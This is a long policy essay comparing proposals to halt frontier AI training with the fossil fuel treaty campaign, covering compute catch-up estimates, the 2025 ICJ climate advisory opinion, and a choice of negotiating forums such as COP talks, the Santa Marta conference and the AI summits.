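Other developers are close to the frontier, judging by the quality of their models. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap varies with the test and the date, and many developers of open models choose test problems that show their models at their best. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and if American companies stopped today, Chinese developers might match the current frontier within a year.

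The gap is a less reliable guide to what would happen after other developers caught up. Developers who are behind can copy the leaders' published methods and train their models on answers from the leaders' models. After catching up, they would have to find the next improvements themselves and pay for larger experiments, so they might advance more slowly than the leaders do now.

Compute gives a different estimate. Suppose a non-member has a tenth of the computing power of the leading developers. To reach today's level it must double its compute 3.3 times, because 2<sup>3.3</sup> is about 10. If it doubles every 10 months, it needs:

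3.3 × 10 = 33 months

If better algorithms also halve the required compute every 10 months, the non-member's effective compute doubles every 5 months, and it catches up in about 17 months.

The example assumes that the members really stop. It also assumes that the non-member starts with algorithms as good as theirs, uses the same share of its chips for its largest run, doesn't copy or steal a leading model, and can keep expanding without the members' chips, money or researchers. Ten months is a cautious figure for the doubling time. Leading developers have recently doubled their training compute every five or six months, but they could buy all the chips they could afford.

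The table changes some of these assumptions and uses the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms from MIRI's draft.

| Non-member's situation | Algorithms stand still | Needed compute falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every 10 months | 33 months | 14 months |
| Chip controls slow doubling to every 20 months | 66 months | 18 months |
| No new chips at all | Never catches up | 25 months |
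| Relocated companies first double its compute | 23 months | 10 months |

Chip controls delay the non-member much less if algorithms keep improving. Halving the growth of its compute adds 33 months if algorithms stop improving, but only about four if they improve at the recent pace. Even a perfect embargo would hold back a country with a tenth of the frontier's compute for only about two years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow once the leading companies stopped their research, though nobody knows by how much.

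How long an outsider would take to catch up also depends on how much compute it starts with. If its compute doubled every 10 months and algorithms did not improve, a country with a thousandth of the frontier's compute would need about eight years. A halt could therefore begin without most of the world's governments, but if the United States stopped without China, it might have only a year or two to persuade China to join.

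## Using international law to put pressure on producers

A government that wants to approve a new oil field can argue that another country would supply the oil anyway, a problem known as leakage. Opponents can reply that under international law, a state's duties don't disappear when other states neglect theirs. In 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, explained what duties states have on climate change. Campaigners could ask the court a similar question about AI.

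### What an advisory opinion is

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can settle a dispute between countries if they have accepted its authority, and its judgment then binds them. It can also give an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question from a UN body. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council can ask any legal question, and the Assembly can authorise other UN bodies to ask legal questions about their own work. Individual countries and campaign groups can't request an opinion themselves.

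An advisory opinion is not binding, because no country has submitted a dispute for the judges to decide. But *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) explains that such opinions often clarify rules that are binding. A government that ignores an advisory opinion may therefore still be breaking the underlying law.

### From a Pacific classroom to The Hague

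A group of Pacific law students came up with the idea for the climate case in 2019, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Vanuatu's government took it up and recruited other countries to help. In March 2023 the General Assembly adopted their request by consensus (Global Issues' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court’s opinion* (2023)). They sought the court's opinion on what states must do to protect the climate and what legal consequences states face if they cause significant harm.

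At the end of the hearings in December 2024, Judge Sarah Cleveland asked what specific duties fall on states that produce fossil fuels. The law scholars van Asselt and Rao sort the answers into three groups. Several major producers said they had no specific duties, while small island states and other vulnerable countries said that some states had already broken theirs. A middle group, including several European and Latin American countries, accepted the need to move away from fossil fuels but wanted each government to choose its own pace.

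### The duty to prevent harm

The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) bases the answer partly on the climate treaties and partly on customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Under customary law, a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant environmental harm elsewhere. The rule goes back to 1941, when arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farmland in the United States.

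A state doesn't have to guarantee that no harm will happen. It has to act with due diligence, which means making the effort that the circumstances demand. The judges listed several things this involves:

- The state must have laws that control both public bodies and private companies, and must enforce them.
- It must seek out scientific evidence, and can't use uncertainty as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger.
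- It must assess the risks of significant projects, and sometimes notify and consult other states.
- A state with more money and expertise must do more.

The standard also rises with the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, and the Court called it stringent for climate change. Any state can demand that another stop a breach, even if the breach hasn't harmed it. To win compensation, a state would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its own losses.

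States must also cooperate. They don't have to conclude a new treaty, but they must try in good faith to find some form of collective action and consider whether existing treaties are still enough. This gives the Treaty Initiative a reasonable argument that governments should at least discuss its proposal.

### What the Court decided about new extraction

Fossil fuel campaigners cite paragraph 427 most often. In it, the judges wrote that a state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate "may constitute an internationally wrongful act". They said a state could fail in this way through fossil fuel production, consumption, exploration licences or subsidies.

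Some states had argued that the case covered only activities that emit greenhouse gases directly. The judges rejected that argument, so a government can't treat its drilling licences as irrelevant to its climate duties. But they did not prohibit new extraction, name a state that had broken the law or set a date for the end of licensing. Under paragraph 427, the wrongful act is the breach of a duty, not the emission of gases. The Court's formal conclusions do not mention fossil fuels. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wanted a stronger statement on production and set one out in a joint declaration.

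Some accounts make the opinion sound stronger than it is. Oil Change International called it a "binding interpretation" of countries' duties. IISD (2026) reported that the Court requires governments to count the emissions from burning a project's fuel, which are about 75–85% of the total for a barrel of oil. The judges were more cautious, saying that it was important to assess particularly significant projects and that this might have to include the effects of burning the fuel. Van Asselt and Rao conclude that producers must now prove that new projects comply with the law. The opinion does put a burden of proof on states that stay outside the climate treaties and don't cooperate with the members, but that description fits the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement, better than Norway.

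A complete ban on new fields therefore needs an argument that goes beyond the Court's text. In *The State Duty Not to Approve New Fossil Fuels* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Elizabeth Donger argues that approving any new project is incompatible with stringent due diligence. Burning the fuel in existing fields and mines would already exceed the carbon budget for 1.5°C, and Donger argues that precaution requires governments to assume companies will burn the fuel in any new project too.

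Peter Erickson, whose work on leakage has divided campaigners, objected in the comments that some 1.5°C scenarios do include new oil and gas fields, and that new fields can be unnecessary yet still compatible with the target. Donger corrected a statement about the scenarios but replied that the legal argument rests on the carbon budget. That argument is weakest in its assumption about what companies will burn, because a government could promise to close older fields early to make room for a new one. Donger considers such promises too speculative to rely on, and Colombia's reversal suggests why a court might agree.

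### How governments have responded

Vanuatu took the opinion back to the UN General Assembly, which voted on 20 May 2026 to welcome it. The Assembly's record shows 141 votes in favour, 8 against and 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran were among those that voted against. Several large producers voted in favour, including China, Canada, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Pakistan abstained, although it belongs to the treaty bloc.

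The resolution is milder than paragraph 427. The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) urges a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems and an end to inefficient subsidies, but doesn't mention production or exploration licences. It also asks the UN Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance, without implying that any state is responsible for harm. Climate Rights International (2026) criticised the lack of a stronger mandate.

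Some of the 141 states that voted for the resolution had reservations. According to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), Australia said its vote did not mean it agreed with every part of the opinion, and Canada called the resolution's account of the opinion incomplete and at times inaccurate. The vote therefore shows wide support for the Court, but states agree much less about what its opinion requires.

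The opponents were more direct. The American delegate said the Court was wrong to find a duty to prevent harm to the global climate, and that such a duty would interfere with each country's right to manage its own energy. India, which abstained, had also objected to treating the opinion as binding. According to the youth campaigners Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, Russia pointed out that neither the UN climate convention nor the Paris Agreement prohibits extraction. That is correct, but the Court found that states also have duties outside those treaties. Saudi Arabia tried to change the text so that states would take the Court's views into account only "as appropriate", but lost by 97 votes to 34.

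### How courts have used it

Within weeks of the opinion, environmental groups in South Africa cited it in a challenge to offshore drilling permits, according to van Asselt and Rao. The clearest effects on licensing so far have been in Norway, but they came mainly through European law. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found that Norway had not breached the human rights convention when it awarded Arctic exploration licences in 2016. One of the plaintiffs told Energy Daily that the ruling still helped, because the judges had indicated that a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil before it approves a new field.

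A Norwegian appeals court applied that requirement the next month and overturned the approvals for three North Sea fields. Donger writes that the court also dismissed the argument that other producers would replace the oil. The court did not let the government use this replacement, known as leakage, to excuse a missing assessment, though how much oil others would replace is still an economic question.

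The effect on production may be small. A government can carry out a better assessment and approve the same field again. In 2024, a year before the ICJ's opinion, Britain's Supreme Court had already required an assessment of emissions from burning oil, so it is hard to say how much difference the opinion has made. Fergus Green told Gas Outlook that the recent rulings together would expose new projects to much greater legal and political scrutiny.

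### Whether the duty covers a danger from AI

No government seems to have proposed asking the ICJ about frontier AI. If one did, the first difficulty would be that the court's climate opinion concerns environmental harm. A chemical leak caused by an AI system would count as environmental harm, but the disasters that campaigners fear most would harm people directly or spread through computers.

An older case offers a broader rule. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far this rule extends to computers. In 2015 UN experts included a version covering cyberattacks in a list of voluntary norms, and Britain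 and New Zealand have since doubted that a specific binding rule exists.

It is less of an obstacle that no catastrophe has happened yet. Under the climate opinion, the duty to prevent harm can apply before any harm has occurred, and judges should consider likelihood and severity together. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, likewise included a low probability of disastrous harm in its definition of risk. But its draft rules cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. A pandemic would fit that description better than a financial crash, but a court might still ask whether the state that hosted an AI developer was responsible for what a terrorist did with the model.

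In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) avoid some of these problems by starting from human rights. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life therefore obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, but say the possible harm is too large to wait for certainty.

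This argument would apply even if nobody could show environmental damage, but it depends on giving precaution more legal force than the ICJ did a few months later. The judges used precaution as a guide to how careful a state must be once the duty to prevent harm applies, and did not say that it creates duties in every field. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people under a state's jurisdiction, so they might more clearly oblige the United States to protect Americans than Kenyans.

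### What a state hosting frontier training would have to do

If the duty did apply, the main elements of due diligence could transfer as follows.

| Element | In the climate opinion | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Control emissions by public and private operators | Regulate developers and inspect large clusters |
| Assessment | Study the climate effects of significant projects | Assess dangerous capabilities and security before and during a large run |
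| Consultation | Notify other states when planned activities create certain risks | Warn other states before an unusually risky run |
| Capacity | Expect more from states with greater means | Expect most from the United States and China |

The United States would struggle to meet this standard at present because it does not require permission for training. The AI Act would make it easier for the European Union.

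A government could argue that it had acted diligently, without halting AI development, by requiring tests, better security and independent inspectors. Judges would have a reason to demand more only if they concluded that no such safeguards could make the next model acceptably safe. MIRI believes this about superintelligence, but experts are divided. A court's opinion would therefore be more likely to support the strict safety standards that most Americans prefer than the ban that MIRI wants.

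Under the climate opinion, each state can be responsible for its own breach even when several contribute to the harm. This weakens the excuse an American government might give, that China would train the model anyway. A court would have to take more seriously the fear that a rival would be less careful, since the purpose of due diligence is to reduce the risk.

### Evidence without a scientific consensus

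The ICJ could rely on the IPCC, whose main summaries governments approve line by line, so countries could not easily dispute the basic science in court. AI has no equivalent body. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This shows that many researchers share campaigners' fear, but their opinions are much weaker evidence than measurements of rising temperatures.

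The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which about a hundred experts helped write, comes closer to what a court would need. It found broad agreement that AI at the time could not escape human control, but great disagreement about how likely it was to do so in the following years. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could eventually produce assessments that carry more authority with governments, but it can't create agreement among experts who disagree.

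Campaigners could choose a risk with better evidence, such as cyberattacks, and cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. A judge could accept that these systems can cause harm across borders without believing in superintelligence. But this evidence would be a stronger argument for better safeguards than for a halt.

### Who could win the vote

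A General Assembly request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice needs a simple majority of the countries that vote for or against it. In 1994 the Assembly asked the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever legal, by 78 votes to 43 with 38 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Countries without frontier AI could therefore send a question to the Court over the objections of those that have it, but a bloc of 30 countries would need dozens of allies.

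The Assembly has already agreed on general statements about AI. Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reports that a US-drafted resolution promoting safe and trustworthy AI passed without a vote. In December 2024 the Assembly also affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Neither resolution called on producers to give anything up, so their adoption is weak evidence of how countries would vote on a question that might lead to limits.

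Costa Rica would be a plausible sponsor because it has experience with disarmament treaties. To win over countries that want more AI, it could ask about access to the benefits as well as protection from harm. A question about states' duties to prevent serious cross-border harm from AI would also attract more votes than one about the legality of training superintelligence. But a broader question would make it easier for the judges to give an answer too general to affect developers.

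Timing would be a problem too. The climate opinion came 28 months after the request and about six years after the students had the idea. The Court can work faster. In 2025 it answered an urgent question about Israel's duties towards the UN in ten months. Even at that speed, an opinion on AI would probably come after companies had trained more powerful models.

### What an opinion can do without the producers

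Sceptics can point to nuclear weapons. In 1996 the ICJ said unanimously that states must pursue and conclude talks on nuclear disarmament in good faith. Thirty years later, every country that had nuclear weapons then still has them. The judges also could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. An equally uncertain opinion on AI might help developers, who could present it as permission to continue.

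It would be hard for another country to sue the United States or China over AI at the International Court of Justice. Neither accepts the Court's general authority to hear claims against it, so the other country would need the defendant's consent or a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. The Court's climate opinion hasn't persuaded the American government to restrict drilling, and there is little reason to expect an opinion on AI to have more effect.

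Supporters reply that national judges can use an opinion even when governments ignore it. GPS Daily's *Top court takes aim at fossil fuels in sweeping ruling* reports that courts in countries such as France, Mexico and the Netherlands may have to consider the climate opinion in cases about oil and gas projects. An opinion could also help a government defend a refusal in investor-state arbitration.

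The Netherlands matters most for AI because it licenses ASML's exports of chip-making machines. In 2024 a Dutch appeals court relied on international law to order the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. The Supreme Court later held that the decision belonged to ministers, but told them to reconsider the licence. An advisory opinion on AI might let campaigners bring a similar case about ASML's machines. They would have to link a particular machine to a future danger, which is much harder than linking a part to a warplane already in use.

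American courts would be less promising, because in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that even a binding ICJ judgment did not automatically become enforceable law in the United States. Campaigners could therefore have a better chance of succeeding against the supplier of the equipment than against the companies that train the models.

Insurers could apply pressure without a court order by charging more for a risky activity or refusing to cover it. Several large European insurers stopped covering new coal mines before the ICJ gave its opinion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on the lessons of nuclear power, in which Cristian Trout argues that frontier developers should have to insure against catastrophes, partly because insurers can act almost as regulators.

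An advisory opinion about states would not create that requirement. A legislature would have to pass it, or national courts would have to hold developers liable often enough to worry insurers. Without either, insurers might restrict the use of AI rather than its development. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. Such exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, while a well-funded developer could keep training models without insurance.

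## Choosing where to negotiate

The International Court of Justice told states in 2025 to cooperate on climate change in good faith, but left them to decide where. Nearly every country takes part in the UN climate talks, but they have agreed on very little there about fossil fuels. So 57 countries held a separate conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026. Governments that wanted to limit frontier AI would also have to choose between a forum that includes everyone and one that can reach a decision.

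### Fossil fuels in the UN climate talks

Members of the UN climate convention meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, they called on each other to phase down "unabated" coal power, which comes from power stations that don't capture their carbon dioxide. A draft had said "phase out", but India and China insisted on the weaker wording. At COP28 in Dubai two years later, countries extended the idea to oil and gas. That agreement, as quoted by the International Bar Association, called on countries "to contribute to" a list of goals that included transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems. Each government could decide how much to contribute, and neither text mentioned licences for new mines or fields.

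At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, President Lula proposed a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai promise. More than 80 countries supported it, but the final agreement did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil promised to write a roadmap itself, as a voluntary initiative.

COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 after 49 hours of overtime, according to AFP's *COP31 Ends In Failure As Nations Clash Over Fossil Fuels* (2026). Turkey and Australia, which ran the talks together, had offered a cover decision, a political statement that accompanies the more detailed decisions. The text recalled the Dubai agreement without naming fossil fuels, but set a scale and a deadline for carbon capture. The EU, Britain, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands rejected it, according to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026). The Australian chair, Chris Bowen, said afterwards that the EU and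 others had insisted on the fossil fuel wording, while Saudi Arabia said "these words must be out" (Goodfellow, *The COP We Need #7*, 2026).

News reports called this a collapse. In *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal*, Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun (2026) wrote that the last time the talks failed to produce a deal adopted by all was in Copenhagen in 2009. Several veterans of the talks thought the comparison too harsh, and told Carbon Brief (*Experts*, 2026) that cover decisions are optional and that governments had adopted other decisions in Antalya, including one on a just transition. According to Farhana Yamin, a climate lawyer, the countries that wanted more ambition had never before rejected the weakest text on offer.

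### What consensus allows

The convention's members have never agreed on a rule for voting, so they decide matters of substance by consensus, meaning that nobody present formally objects. A chair has some discretion, and in Cancún in 2010 Mexico's foreign minister, as chair, declared a consensus although Bolivia was still objecting. Overruling Saudi Arabia and its allies, or the EU, would be much riskier.

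Under consensus rules, a few determined countries can block wording, but no country can add wording that others oppose. In Antalya, the EU and the island states used their veto to stop a text they considered too weak, but they didn't get a stronger one.

It is harder to say how many countries really oppose a roadmap. At COP30, Brazil's officials kept an informal list of about as many opponents as supporters, but the leaked list included some countries that had also backed the roadmap. One likely reason is that countries negotiate in blocs, and a bloc's spokesman may not represent every member.

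The same confusion returned at COP31. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the EU claimed the support of 130 countries, while blocs that together include more than 100 developing countries declined to back the roadmap. Those figures add up to more countries than exist, so some governments must be counted on both sides. The account comes from the Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the EU, and relies on unnamed sources. Still, it is evidence against the idea that only a handful of oil exporters objected. Many poorer countries resented that rich countries demanded they give up fossil fuels but offered no new money. Even the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign accused wealthy countries of using the wording as a smokescreen.

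Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 that countries should be able to vote as a last resort. COP31 postponed the proposal yet again on 9 November 2026, according to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung report that countries also failed to agree on a separate item about how they make decisions and carried it over to the next COP.

Voting might not have saved the roadmap anyway. A two-thirds majority would take about 130 votes if every country took part. The EU reportedly claimed roughly that much support in Antalya, but only 80 or so countries had publicly supported the roadmap at COP30. Countries made quicker progress on matters that needed no consensus. Around 80 signed a voluntary target in Antalya for electricity to supply 35% of the energy people use by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Because that target concerns energy demand, a government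 can support it while issuing new drilling licences.

### The Santa Marta conference

Colombia and the Netherlands chose a pointed location for their conference, since Santa Marta is Colombia's largest coal port and the Netherlands is one of its main customers. They invited only countries they considered willing. The best independent account is *High-level Segment of the First Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. The 57 countries that attended burn about a third of the world's fossil fuels and produce about a fifth. They included Canada, Norway, Australia, Brazil and Nigeria, all large producers of oil, gas or coal. The United States, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia were absent. Only 27 of the countries sent a minister, deputy minister or ambassador.

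The co-hosts replaced most of the prepared speeches with small discussions in which ministers sat beside Indigenous leaders and representatives of cities and regions. Nobody blocked anything, partly because there was no agreed text to block. Governments compared how they had closed mines, and exporters explained how much their budgets depended on oil. Some participants said credit rating agencies had downgraded countries that announced a phase-down.

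The conference ended with plans for further work:

- A new scientific panel will publish transition roadmaps every year until 2035. The IPCC takes six or seven years to finish an assessment.
- Three working groups will study national roadmaps, the debts and subsidies that keep countries dependent on fossil fuels, and trade.
- A steering committee will bring together the leaders of existing coalitions and the hosts of past and future conferences.

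The roadmaps come closest to limiting production. Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement cover emissions inside a country's borders, so Norway's pledge leaves out emissions from burning the oil it exports. A roadmap could include exports, but roadmaps are voluntary, and the announced outcomes did not include a proposal that every country present commit to writing one. Several European governments took roadmaps to COP31, and the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign found almost no new policies in them. The campaign has an interest in showing that voluntary plans fall short, but the Santa Marta outcomes would not require a government to do more.

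Some governments feared that the new forum would weaken the UN talks. One warned that reluctant countries could now refuse to discuss energy at the UN because another process existed for it. Nigeria made a similar point when it asked that Santa Marta not run parallel to the UN talks. The risk seems modest, since Saudi Arabia had kept fossil fuels out of earlier UN texts without that excuse.

### The outcome report and the campaign's reading of it

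Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes governments' response to a proposed fossil fuel treaty as muted. Panama, Malawi, Ghana and Vanuatu wanted one, but other countries thought it would take too long, undermine the Paris Agreement or drive producers away from the process.

In June 2026 Colombia and the Netherlands published a 176-page report on the conference. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Santa Marta Report Analysis* describes the report as the strongest global support so far for a fossil fuel treaty, but notes that most of it records what participants said. The countries did not negotiate the text, and most of it is not the co-hosts' formal position. The co-hosts present their own views mainly in a ten-point "Santa Marta Vision" and a list of five pathways.

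The Initiative counts half of the ten points as arguments for its treaty, but the passages it quotes from them are much more general. They call for "additional mechanisms, initiatives and agreements" alongside the UN talks, which could equally mean a treaty or a club of buyers and sellers. The co-hosts' summary of government positions does name a binding treaty as something that could help the transition.

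The Initiative also reports that 80% of the participating sectors called for a new international instrument. These sectors were groups such as trade unions, academics and social movements, not governments. In the press release, Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Santa Marta Conference* (2026), a Colombian campaigner makes the stronger claim that 80% demanded a fossil fuel treaty specifically. According to the Initiative's own analysis, the co-hosts used participation in the treaty effort as one criterion for inviting countries, so some support for a treaty was to be expected. The reluctance of so many other guests is more informative.

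Tuvalu and Ireland will host the second conference. The official website, *2nd Conference on the Just Transition Away from Fossil Fuels*, lists a meeting in the Pacific in July 2027 and an earlier one in Ireland, but gives no exact dates. The hosts presented their plans in September under three headings: planning the transition, paying for it and changing the real economy. Solomon Times' *Tuvalu and Ireland outline plans for 2027 fossil fuel transition conference* (2026) does not mention a treaty. The Initiative wants the conference to move towards a negotiating mandate. Tuvalu is a sympathetic host because it belongs to the treaty bloc, but Ireland has not joined the bloc, and Colombia, which championed the treaty in Santa Marta, has since left the coalition.

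### Four routes to a fossil fuel treaty

In the sixth of their options papers, Derler and colleagues identify four places where governments could start negotiating. The table gives the main advantage and drawback of each.

| Route | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Every member has a vote and none has a veto | Supporters need a large majority, and opponents can join the talks to weaken the text |
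| UN climate convention | It already has a secretariat and links to climate finance and national pledges | A few producers can block the mandate or the text |
| UN Environment Assembly | It has launched environmental treaties before | It usually works by consensus, so the same producers can stall it |
| Standalone process | Willing countries choose the rules and can vote | They must pay for it themselves, and large producers may ignore the result |

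Negotiating through the UN General Assembly may be quicker than campaigners expect. According to an article on changemakr.asia, it would require a two-thirds majority and probably many years. The article also lists the nuclear ban treaty among those negotiated outside the UN, but the General Assembly mandated those negotiations in December 2016. Negotiators adopted the text in July 2017 without the nuclear powers, which boycotted the talks. The Assembly can also adopt a text that has failed elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and a week later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

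The climate convention's main strength is that nearly every country belongs to it, but its membership is shrinking. In January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave.

The Environment Assembly launched talks on a plastics treaty in 2022. The talks are a discouraging precedent for supply-side policy because oil-producing countries fought hard against any limit on plastic production. The talks reached a stalemate in Geneva in August 2025. In *Potential ways forward for the Global Plastics Treaty*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, suggests moving the negotiations to the General Assembly or starting again among like-minded countries.

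The usual model for a standalone process is the landmine treaty. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and the negotiators refused the exceptions the United States wanted. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. Supporters got a strict treaty quickly because they would not wait for the largest military powers, but those powers did not sign it.

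The Treaty Initiative seems to be heading for a standalone process, though it has not ruled out the UN. According to e-mc2.gr, it has avoided writing a draft treaty, partly because opponents could then argue over every comma and verb. Among AI campaigners, MIRI has instead published a complete text, but no government has agreed to negotiate on it.

### Where governments discuss AI

AI has no equivalent of the climate convention, which has a permanent secretariat and which nearly every country has joined. Governments discuss AI mainly in three places.

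At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later hosts widened the agenda, and the title changed from AI Safety Summit in Bletchley to AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration built around voluntary cooperation.

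The same trade-off exists in fossil fuel policy. NewClimate Institute's *Exploring Actionable Pathways for a TAFF Roadmap* (2026) compares four kinds of fossil fuel roadmap and finds that the more international agreement a roadmap needs, the less ambitious it can be.

Alongside its scientific panel, the UN set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and lost by 117 votes to 2. The founding resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each is supposed to end with a summary by its chairs, much like Santa Marta, rather than a negotiated decision. The resolution also excludes military AI. The same exclusion would be a serious gap in any limit on training, because a government could move a forbidden run to a military data centre.

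The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before their agreement on nuclear weapons. Neither government has published a commitment to limit training. They also prefer different settings for negotiations. China has backed a leading role for the UN and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Trump has rejected international control of AI, though that might not rule out a deal he negotiated himself.

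| Forum | American and Chinese participation | What it can produce | What a limit on training would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Both, though the United States refused to sign in Paris | Declarations and promises by companies | A permanent body and binding rules |
| UN panel and Dialogue | China supports them, while the United States opposed the panel | Scientific assessments and summaries | A negotiating mandate that covers military AI |
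| Talks between the two countries | Both | A limit on most of the world's frontier training | Trust, inspections and a way for others to join |

A host could put severe risks back on the summits' agenda. Switzerland, which plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027, has long experience of hosting arms talks. But each host has about a year to prepare and then hands over to another with different priorities.

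### When a coalition of the willing is enough

A coalition without the largest producers can still keep a subject on the agenda, agree on definitions and prepare a text. For fossil fuels, its members' own restraint can also do some good, even if leakage cancels part of the benefit. The landmine treaty worked similarly, because each country that cleared its mines protected its own people whether or not the United States joined.

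A coalition on AI could do the preparatory work just as well. Its members could, for example, test inspection methods at their own data centres and share the results with anyone who needed them later. But their restraint would achieve far less, because the United States and China have most of the computing power.

This is a good reason to start with those two countries. Consensus works badly among nearly 200 governments partly because a country loses little by blocking a text. In talks between two governments, each would still have a veto, but these are the two whose compliance matters most. The negotiators would also have fewer interests to reconcile and could discuss inspections in private.

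The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), from which the fossil fuel campaign took its name, began this way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries objected that the nuclear powers were promising too little, and won a binding article on disarmament talks before the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968. In a milder example from climate diplomacy, presidents Obama and Xi announced their countries' emissions targets together in November 2014, which helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later.

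Starting with bilateral talks also has risks. The talks might never begin, or a dispute over trade or Taiwan could suddenly end them. The two governments might also agree on a limit that protected their own lead. Other countries therefore have reason to organise without waiting, especially those that supply chips and chipmaking machines.

An invitation-only conference like Santa Marta would suit these suppliers better than the UN, because Taiwan is not a UN member. The Netherlands would be a natural host, as it co-hosted Santa Marta and licenses ASML's exports. Inviting Taiwan as a government would probably keep China away, but the hosts could invite Taiwan as a customs territory, as the World Trade Organization does.

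Such a group could also prepare for a draft agreement from the United States and China. The countries without nuclear weapons won their article on disarmament because the treaty needed their signatures. An AI agreement would need the suppliers' help to track new chips, and in return the suppliers could ask for a vote on its council or guaranteed access to existing models.
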